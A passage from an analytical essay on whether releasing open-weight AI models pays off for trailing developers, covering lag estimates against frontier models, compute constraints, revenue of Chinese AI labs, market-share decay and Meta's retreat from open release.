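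American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable for K3, which the company disputes. This accusation is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak results on cyberattacks support it. Those results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

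Distillation could produce a weakness like this, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and would give Moonshot few useful answers to train on. (The testers switched these safeguards off.) But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had put less work into hacking than into web design.

Distillation also can't replace a developer's own research. Training a model to reason or to work as an agent usually takes a lot of trial and error by the model, and the developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute. A leader can cut off access to the outputs used for distillation by blocking accounts or reserving its best model for selected customers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that stronger defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American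 rules on computing, were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

None of this depends on publishing weights. If anything, publishing them weakens the benefit, because competitors can run the released model themselves and train on its outputs, and the developer can't stop them by blocking their accounts.

### Chips to rent

A trailing developer's efficiency gains also have to keep up with growth in the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the record triples in about 11 months, which would offset a threefold efficiency gain if the trailing developer's own compute stayed the same.

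Trailing developers have kept close with much smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-5's 150. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, a trailing developer can make up for a tenfold difference in compute for a single training run by waiting half a year. It still has to pay for its own experiments in the meantime.

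Chinese developers may soon have less compute. American export controls restrict which chips they can buy, and many rent computers instead. MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai rents most of it, so new American rules limiting access to data centers outside China could affect both. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

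A longer wait between models would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last. Suppose each is 64 days behind on release, like K3.1 Pro, and no other company publishes a better open model. The lag would average about five months if releases were six months apart, and about eight if they were 12 months apart. In the 12-month case, it would reach about 14 months just before the next release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

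Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between Chinese and American developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot quickly make enough advanced chips. After that, much depends on export rules, smuggling and the progress of Chinese chipmakers.

### How far behind, and by whose tests

Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months. The table compares figures from Epoch AI and Raschka with a US government estimate from CAISI (2026) and a British one from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The latest cyber result comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

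| Source | Date or period | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 – October 2025 | Best open models, many tests | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January – May 2026 | Best open models, many tests | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
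| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, several tests | 93 days |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open model on each day of the period and finding the latest date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows from four months to six.

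Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The frontier score was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the average was 7 points. The gap seems to have grown slightly, but the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months, so the change may not mean much.

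Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than Epoch AI's average partly because he measured soon after a release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Epoch AI's average includes many days long after a release, when the lag has had time to grow.

Measured lags are longer on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. CAISI, which included some private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA, close to the 91% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

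CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

- Odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400).

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800 and GPT-5.5's at 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes the comparison fairer than one with tests picked by DeepSeek. The estimates still depend on giving five fields equal weight, and V4 Pro did poorly in one of them, cyberattacks.

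AISI found that open models' lag on cyberattacks had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI later put the lag at 6–7 months, but it used different tests, so the lag may not have widened again. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made in April 2026.

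Ordinary users may see a smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and finished ahead of it in the general text ranking run by the AI evaluator Arena. But Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own work, even though K3 beat it on their combined tests.

I think the best open models were three to four months behind on public tests in late 2026, and perhaps twice that on unfamiliar or difficult work. The second figure is less certain because the private test results are mostly from the spring.

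### Why a steady lag settles little

A lag that stays near four months shows that trailing developers keep up with the leaders' pace, but not whether releasing their models helps them do it. Without release, the lag might have grown to six months, because trailing developers would have lost users' feedback and good recruits. It might equally have shrunk to three, because the leaders would have had fewer ideas to borrow.

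The lag of open models also changes when a company changes its release policy. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while GLM-5.1, the best open model at the time, scored 149.9 and the frontier was at 157.7. Open models were therefore almost 8 points behind. If Meta had published the weights, open models would have been less than 3 points behind without any advance in research.

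Meta can afford far more compute than Z.ai, which could easily account for the difference between them, so Muse Spark doesn't show that a trailing developer does better by staying closed. A fair test would compare open and closed developers with similar budgets and staff over several generations of models. I know of no such comparison.

### Do cheap models starve the leaders of money?

A trailing developer could also narrow the gap by slowing the leaders down. The leaders may have less money for research if free models force them to cut prices.

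In 2025, Anthropic took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on serving, which left $1.8 billion for everything else, including research. If it had lost 30% of its customers to open models, its serving costs would also have fallen, and it would have kept about $1.26 billion. If it had instead kept all its customers by cutting prices 30%, its serving costs would have stayed the same, and it would have kept only $0.45 billion. Open models can therefore reduce a developer's funds much more by pushing prices down than by taking customers away.

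So far, though, Anthropic's income has grown enormously, reaching an annual rate of more than $65 billion in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open models were growing quickly at the same time. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that had passed through OpenAI's API at the end of March. The market was evidently growing fast enough for both, though Anthropic might have earned even more without open competition.

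Competition from cheap models has not yet left the leading developers short of money for research, but a price war still could. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic would have about $26 billion a year left after the cost of serving its models, if serving still took 60% of revenue as it did in 2025. That is more than six times what it spent on research compute in 2025. A 30% price cut would reduce the remainder to $6.5 billion, which would probably not cover its research in 2026.

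The leaders' research also depends on investors. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 exceeded its revenue by $5.2 billion, so outside money paid for more than half of them. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. The owners must commit most of that money long before any customer pays for the results. If investors decided that free models would keep prices low for good, they could cut research budgets before revenue fell. The release of R1 in January 2025 caused such a scare, but spending on data centers soon recovered.

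Google and Meta are harder to deprive of funds because advertising pays for much of what they do. Trailing developers depend even more on investors than Anthropic does. Z.ai spent more than $11 for every dollar it took in during the first half of 2025. If it had given everything away, it would have needed only about a tenth more outside money, so it could withstand low prices for as long as investors were willing to cover its losses.

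### When AI does the research

Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

At the time, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, because leaders can run more of the best models than their competitors.

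Using AI to help with research widens the gap only if leading developers gain more from it than trailing ones. If AI let a leader do twice as much research per chip and a trailing developer 1.5 times as much, a 10:1 compute gap would have the effect of a gap of about 13:1.

AI help for researchers could also be expensive. At a hypothetical $2,000 of AI use per researcher per day, a company with 300 researchers would spend $150 million over 250 working days, slightly more than Z.ai was spending a year on its whole staff in early 2025. A leader that runs its own models would pay less than an outside customer, but it could otherwise use those chips to earn money or train something else.

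Trailing developers can automate research too, using their own models or one another's. Open release helps them do this, since K3 is available to Z.ai as well as to Moonshot. If everyone's research sped up equally, the lag in months would shrink, because both sides would make the same progress in less time. But the leaders have better models, including some they haven't released, and far more chips to run them on.

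Suppose the leader's score has been rising by 2 points a month and a trailing developer is four months, or 8 points, behind. The leader then speeds up to 4 points a month while the trailing developer continues at 2. After a year, the gap in scores has quadrupled to 32 points, but the lag has only doubled, to eight months. The lag alone therefore understates how quickly the leader is pulling away.

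Public models did not yet show such a divergence in late 2026. K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release in November than K3 had been in July. However, the divergence would appear first in the models that leaders keep to themselves, and public scores do not include those.

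## Whether adoption becomes lasting income

A trailing developer has to fund its next model, but openly releasing the current one can attract many users without earning much money, because downloads are free. To make a profit from the model, a company has to run it and charge customers enough for its output to cover more than the costs. At each of these steps, the money may go to a company other than the developer.

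Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a programming assistant built on an open model. The company that makes the assistant buys $5 worth of tokens from a host, and the host spends $3 of that on computers, mostly on chips. The model developer's income from this depends on what it does besides releasing the model. These figures are invented and leave out staff and marketing.

| What the developer does | Collects | Pays for computers | Has left |
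|---|---|---|---|
| Only publishes the weights | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Charges the host 30% | $1.50 | $0 | $1.50 |
| Serves the model itself | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| Serves the model and makes the assistant | $20 | $3 | $17 |

Most of the money in this example goes to whoever deals with the customer. A developer that only publishes the weights earns nothing, no matter how popular the assistant becomes.

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, observes that Chinese developers often cannot benefit directly from their overseas traffic, because the platforms that host their models take the profits. Chip sellers have also benefited, with Nvidia's revenue rising from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga, though demand for closed models accounts for much of that.

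### How fast the hosts arrive

A developer can lose most of the business of serving its own model within weeks. *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) follows one case, which 张 recounts in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered it on OpenRouter at half its normal price. Other hosts began serving it within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai.

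In those 20 days, the share of the model's OpenRouter tokens served by Z.ai, its developer, fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model rose 17%, but Z.ai's daily volume fell about 70%.

One model on one marketplace is a small sample. Flash models are designed to be cheap to run, so many companies can host them, whereas a model as large as Kimi K3 needs a dozen expensive chips. But more than ten companies were offering K3 a month after its weights were released. A model's size seems to affect how many companies compete to host it and how far they can cut prices, but not whether it attracts competing hosts at all.

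Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so if the estimate covered all spending, customers would be paying $6 billion to $12 billion a year for its models. That seems too high, and the 8% probably describes a narrower market, such as OpenRouter.

Developers can try to recover some of this money through licenses. Moonshot's K3 license is the strictest example. Z.ai also has revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud companies now. In October 2026 Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, and agreed to share the revenue with Z.ai. Neither company has disclosed the split.

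### Many tokens, little money

In 2025 customers still bought mostly closed models, even where open ones were much cheaper. In a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Taboga cites the study, and Brian Eastwood described it for the MIT Sloan School of Management in January 2026.

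Those averages differ by a factor of eight, but Taboga also gives the price difference as about sixfold. Both could be right if the smaller figure is an average of separate comparisons, such as monthly ones. The discrepancy hardly matters for a developer's income. Open models had 20% of the tokens, so they would have received 3% of the spending if closed tokens cost eight times as much, and 4% if they cost six times as much.

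The study estimated that moving more use to open models would be worth around $25 billion a year. Much of that would be savings for customers, so the developers of open models could not expect to earn that amount.

Taboga's own estimates from OpenRouter show a large shift since then. The table's figures are in trillions of tokens a week. The four American companies are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

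| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

DeepSeek released R1 on the first of these dates, and a year later the four companies' share had barely changed. Nearly all of the fall came in the next six months. But their volume also grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, so customers were mostly adding open models rather than abandoning closed ones. (The 80% in the earlier study counted every closed model, not just those of four companies, so the two series don't join up exactly.)

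Chinese models kept gaining. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that they processed 55% of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week of 2–8 November, their 28th week in a row ahead of American models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed a quarter of the total.

Spending has shifted to open models far less than usage has. Vercel, an American company whose software connects applications to AI models, found that open models processed 29% of its customers' tokens in June 2026 but accounted for under 4% of their spending, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). A token from an open model therefore cost Vercel's customers about a tenth as much, on average, as one from a closed model. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies, with combined AI budgets of more than $4 billion. Open models accounted for 4% of what these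 companies spent on models, and 89% of that 4% went to Chinese models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, but its figure is close to Vercel's.

Developers may receive only part of even that small amount. Menlo's survey shows which models companies paid to use. If a company pays an American host for Kimi, that counts as spending on a Chinese model even if the host pays Moonshot, Kimi's developer, nothing.

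### Who is missing from OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) explains that a programmer who uses OpenRouter can change models by editing one line. By 2026, most of its biggest users were coding tools and other agents, which use huge numbers of tokens and gain a lot from lower prices. OpenRouter doesn't cover AI developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, or large companies with negotiated contracts.

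OpenRouter is also small. Chinese models were processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to a Chinese official cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. That is more than twice what all models on OpenRouter processed in a week that July. The host Fireworks alone was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day around August, several times OpenRouter's volume.

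Ordinary businesses have changed suppliers much more slowly. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Among those that bought any AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open or Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. The figure counts companies rather than money or tokens, and it leaves out any company that runs open models on its own machines. Still, OpenRouter's rankings are a poor guide to a trailing developer's place among business customers.

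### What customers buy besides the model

Taboga argues that customers usually want a service that includes the model, rather than the weights alone. A programming assistant, for example, also needs software that writes the prompts, calls the model repeatedly, and recovers from failures. It needs tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and a way to look up facts more recent than the model's training. Someone has to supply enough computers to make it fast, and business customers expect contracts that cover security, uptime and support. Taboga calls these complementary assets, and publishing the weights does not transfer any of them.

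Banks, hospitals and governments often cannot use a model unless a company accepts legal responsibility for how their data is handled, and releasing the weights does not meet that requirement. Chinese developers have a further difficulty because Chinese law obliges them to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. But an American host can run the same model and sign the contract. Airbnb, for example, used approved American providers for its Chinese models. Distrust of China may therefore reduce Chinese developers' income more than it reduces the use of their models.

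Customers also face switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to another supplier. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations is more useful to that person than a new one. A company may have connected Claude Code to its program files, set up passwords and permissions for it, and written tests based on how it behaves. Models with the same test scores may also differ in speed, in whether they handle images or sound, and in how cautiously or informally they write, so one may not be a perfect replacement for another.

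Taboga takes the high price of closed models on OpenRouter as evidence that users pay to avoid these costs. But changing models is easiest on OpenRouter, which weakens this evidence. Customers there may have thought that the better model was worth the higher price. A small difference in reliability becomes a large one on long jobs. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time and the second 36%. A customer with such a job could reasonably pay eight times as much per token for a model that scored slightly higher.

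Free software spread widely in the 1990s, yet companies that sold software survived by adding support, security and databases, or by renting out computers to run the free programs. Only some organizations had the engineers to use free code directly, and Taboga expects the same will be true of open model weights. The comparison fits Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers, better than it fits a trailing developer such as Moonshot, which has to recover the cost of training. Volunteers wrote much of the free software, and the companies that made money from it often had not written it.

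Taboga counts customers' conversations and corrections among the leaders' assets too, since a developer can use them to train its next model. A rival can try to get at the same knowledge by distillation, but Taboga expects that to work poorly on long tasks. The copy learns what the original did in situations the original got into, and not how to recover from its own mistakes:

- Chance of at least one departure from the original's behavior = 1 − (1 − chance per step)^(number of steps).

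If the copy has a 1% chance of a departure at each step, it has a 63% chance of at least one in a 100-step task, assuming the steps are independent. A developer can reduce this problem by training the copy further on its own attempts. An open developer has a more basic difficulty because it usually doesn't see the conversations that other hosts handle.

### Customers who switched

Lindy, a company in San Francisco with 25 employees, changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. Its monthly AI bill had grown larger than its payroll. 凤凰网 reports that the change cut the cost of running models by about 95%, saving several million dollars a year. Tasks succeeded as often as before, with slightly longer waits.

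The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the defaults for all its engineers. It moved routine work, such as reviewing code and summarizing documents, off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its spending on AI fell by almost half while its token use kept growing quickly.

These companies report their own savings, and companies that tried to switch and gave up are less likely to talk about it. But these cases show that switching costs can be small compared with the savings. Coinbase, for example, sends requests through one internal system that can pass them to any model, so its engineers did not each have to change their tools.

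The ease of switching also makes these customers hard to keep, and a customer won from a leader on price alone brings in much less than the leader lost. For every $100 Lindy used to spend on models, DeepSeek or a host can now collect only about $5, and Lindy could switch again as soon as another company published a better model.

Many customers use both open and closed models. Ruben Garcia Jr., a programmer in Dallas, spends around $700 a month on AI, according to 虎嗅, citing a Rest of World report. He spends $500 of that on Claude and ChatGPT for planning and checking, and $200 on MiniMax, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo for about 90% of the tasks. One programmer's spending is weak evidence, but it follows the same pattern as Vercel's figures.

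### What the developers earn

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the summary of Epoch AI's study in its *Geopolitics of AI*. ByteDance earns the most of the six, about $4 billion a year in September 2026, followed by Alibaba at $2.4 billion. Those two figures mainly cover sales of access to models. The other four companies sell little besides AI.

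| Developer | Revenue, annual rate | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% (first half of 2026) | 2.4 billion yuan (first half of 2025) |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion | not public | not public |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | 45% (January–July 2026) | 715 million yuan (January–July 2026) |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% (first half of 2026) | $512 million (January–September 2025) |

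Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before paying for research and most salaries. The margins for Z.ai and MiniMax are estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which puts Anthropic's at about 65%. The figure for Z.ai's loss comes from The Politic's *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China*, and the figure for MiniMax's from *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*. Both losses predate most of the companies' growth, so they aren't comparable with the 2026 revenue.

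An annual rate is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue actually collected in the past year. Epoch AI put DeepSeek's annual rate at about $1 billion, while Rhodium put it at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing* (2026). The estimates may differ mostly because they were made at different times, as DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August.

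#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took in only 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of 2026. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* takes these figures from reports by The Information and Bloomberg. DeepSeek's gross margin on its API was 82.9%, higher than the overall margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its own overall margin was only 44.6%, and a likely reason is its free chatbot, which has about 130 million monthly users.

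In the same seven months, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on renting computers and buying chips, or 23 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Its loss was much smaller than this spending because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years, even though the companies that supplied the computers were paid immediately.

Other companies can host an open model, so a developer that charges a high margin on it risks being undercut. DeepSeek nevertheless raised the output price of V4-Pro on 17 August from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 otherwise. If most customers stay with DeepSeek's own service at those prices, it must offer something that other hosts do not. OpenRouter's rankings don't show whether customers have stayed, because they count a model's tokens across all hosts.

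#### Z.ai and MiniMax

In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. The gross margin on this work was 48.8%, compared with 18.9% for its API. Installations suit an open developer because the customer pays for engineers and support rather than for the weights. But each one takes a lot of labor, and Z.ai said the cost of delivering and maintaining them limited its growth. In the first half of 2026, they made up only 13.5% of revenue.

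Z.ai's annualized revenue grew more than twentyfold between January and August 2026, from $74 million. 虎嗅's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了* (2026) reports that Z.ai raised its API prices by 101% in the first half of the year while processing about forty times as many tokens. Customers will evidently pay more for an open model when it improves enough. Z.ai's API margin also improved, but only to 24.6%. Overall, the company went from slow growth with good margins to fast growth with thin ones, and 26 other companies could be selling its latest model within three weeks of release.

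Few users of MiniMax's apps pay, although having its own apps in principle puts the company in the best position in the example of the $20 assistant. The apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million, about 6%, paid. Their gross margin was 4.7%, against 69.4% for MiniMax's API and business services. ChatGPT's paying share was similar, at 5%, but its subscriptions started at $20 a month, compared with about 55 yuan ($8) for MiniMax's video app.

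MiniMax lost $512 million in that period, about twice the gap between its revenue and its operating expenses. The rest of the loss presumably comes from accounting items, such as changes in the value of investors' shares before the company went public, rather than spending on AI.

#### Moonshot, and where the money comes from

Moonshot's annualized revenue rose from about $300 million in June 2026 to about $1 billion by September. Between those dates it released K3, priced well above other Chinese models, and had more would-be subscribers than it could serve. This shows that a developer can publish its best model and still sell a great deal of access to it. Whether those sales are profitable is unknown, because Moonshot filed for its stock market listing confidentially and its accounts are not public.

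Developers that keep their best models closed can also lose money. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and by 虎嗅's figures, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, while Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026.

For now, investors pay for most of the trailing developers' research. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is almost six times their combined annual revenue, even at September's rate. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion of Chinese AI companies probably depends on the stock market, and expects the state to invest in chips rather than in these developers.

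Alibaba can wait longer for a return. Its cloud business took in $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, and its chief executive credits open models with increasing demand for computing. He has an incentive to say so, and an Alibaba insider told the Financial Times the opposite. The growth would also be evidence for open release only if it were larger among customers who use Qwen than among others.

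### How quickly a model loses value

Customers leave a model when something better appears. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens, using weekly data on 358 model versions sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its price, and tracked its share of the platform's total revenue. They began measuring four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt the version. They counted a version as a frontier model if it was in the top 10% for ability at launch.

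The typical frontier version lost half of its share in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks, and about 96% in a year. Across all versions, the typical share halved in 13 weeks. Developers stopped serving a version at about 16 months, well after it had lost nearly all its value.

Newer versions from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, and price cuts had almost no effect. In the model of demand that Zhang and colleagues estimate, the decline follows a simple rule:

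- Rate at which a version loses share = how strongly customers respond to ability × how fast rivals' ability grows.

A developer cannot slow this decline by making the old model cheaper or better known. The old model's share falls twice as fast if rivals improve twice as fast.

How quickly a frontier version loses its share of tokens varies widely by use. In programming, the share halved in nine weeks. In role-play, halving took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. A trailing developer whose users want translation may have longer to earn back its costs than one whose users write code, though programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies.

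A version's revenue can hold up while its share falls if the market is growing. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after that year brought in only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big developers did, and if its revenue had grown only as fast as theirs, the fall would have been 67% to 78%. In a market that did not grow, a version that lost 7% of its revenue every week would earn about 14 weeks' worth of its starting revenue over its life, or roughly $143 million if it began at $10 million a week.

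These rates come from customers who can leave easily, and companies with long contracts and thoroughly tested systems will take longer to move. For an open model, the rates cover only part of the developer's loss, because Zhang and colleagues track each model version, regardless of which company serves it. Suppose a model's market share halves in 12 weeks and, as with GLM 5.3 Flash, the developer's portion of the model's business falls to a quarter of what it was. The developer then keeps an eighth of its original market share.

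A developer's ability to build the next model holds its value much longer than the current model does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version of a model loses 96% of its value a year, while what the developer carries over to the next version loses 39% to 50%. Lasting income therefore has to come from a succession of models, or from customers who stay while the models change.

Rapid decline also helps trailing developers, because the leaders' models lose customers just as quickly and everyone has to compete again every few months. But it makes delays very damaging. Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro after 16 weeks, about when a typical frontier version has lost half its share. Moonshot has warned that the loss of its overseas computers could stretch the wait for a new version to a year, by which time a typical version would have about 5% of its share left.

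## Why some developers stop releasing their best models

A typical frontier model loses half its market share in 12 weeks, so its developer may decide that it can't afford to let other hosts sell it. Meta stopped publishing its best model in April 2026, while it was still behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that trailing developers release their models, especially since Meta had almost no income from selling access to models and so seemed to have little to lose by publishing its best one.

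### Meta's change of course

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's open approach in a public letter in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B. He expected open models to succeed as Linux, the free operating system, had. He did not want Meta's products to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules. Meta also did not sell access to models, so giving one away cost it no revenue. On the worry about helping rivals, Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that in such a competitive field, releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". He also thought openness was safer, because governments and large institutions could run the same models as criminals but would have far more compute.

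Analysts also thought Meta gave away Llama's weights to make it easy for other companies to run the model for outside customers. Meta needed this because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it had no cloud business through which to offer its models, as the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out.

Users widely dismissed Llama 4 after its release in April 2025, and Meta later admitted to raising the model's published test scores with specialized versions it had not released (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the family. In June 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rivals with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions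 of dollars.

Zuckerberg's tone changed that July, when he wrote in an essay on superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Fortune (2025) reported that the risks he mentioned included AI becoming "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta ran it in its own apps and gave API access only to selected partners, so it was harder for outsiders to use than competitors' closed models. In Meta's own tests, it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at programming and long agent tasks. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first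 public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026). The release was due "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

Meta took 66 days to publish the weights, releasing them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised model. By then Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days earlier, a much stronger model. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the stronger model is available through an API and a paid programming tool, without weights. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model" (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026), implying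 that Muse Spark had not been one.

Meta therefore kept its promise about a particular model, but it did not go back to publishing its best model.

Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters and can run across two high-end desktop Macs. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked it clearly above every other American open model, but behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already two to three months old. It remained the top American open model for 47 days, until Amazon published Ergo.

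The license is much stricter than Apache 2.0. According to Lambert, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and a company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement to deploy the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train on those outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

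### Moves in both directions

Alibaba also kept its best models closed for a time. It had built its reputation on open Qwen models, but sold its largest ones, such as Qwen3-Max in September 2025, only as a service. It partly reversed this policy in 2026, when, RedMonk notes, it opened the previously closed Qwen3.8-Max at two sizes. The small version, with 27 billion parameters, has an ordinary Apache license, but the full version, with 2.4 trillion, has commercial restrictions that fit Alibaba's plan to collect a share of large users' revenue.

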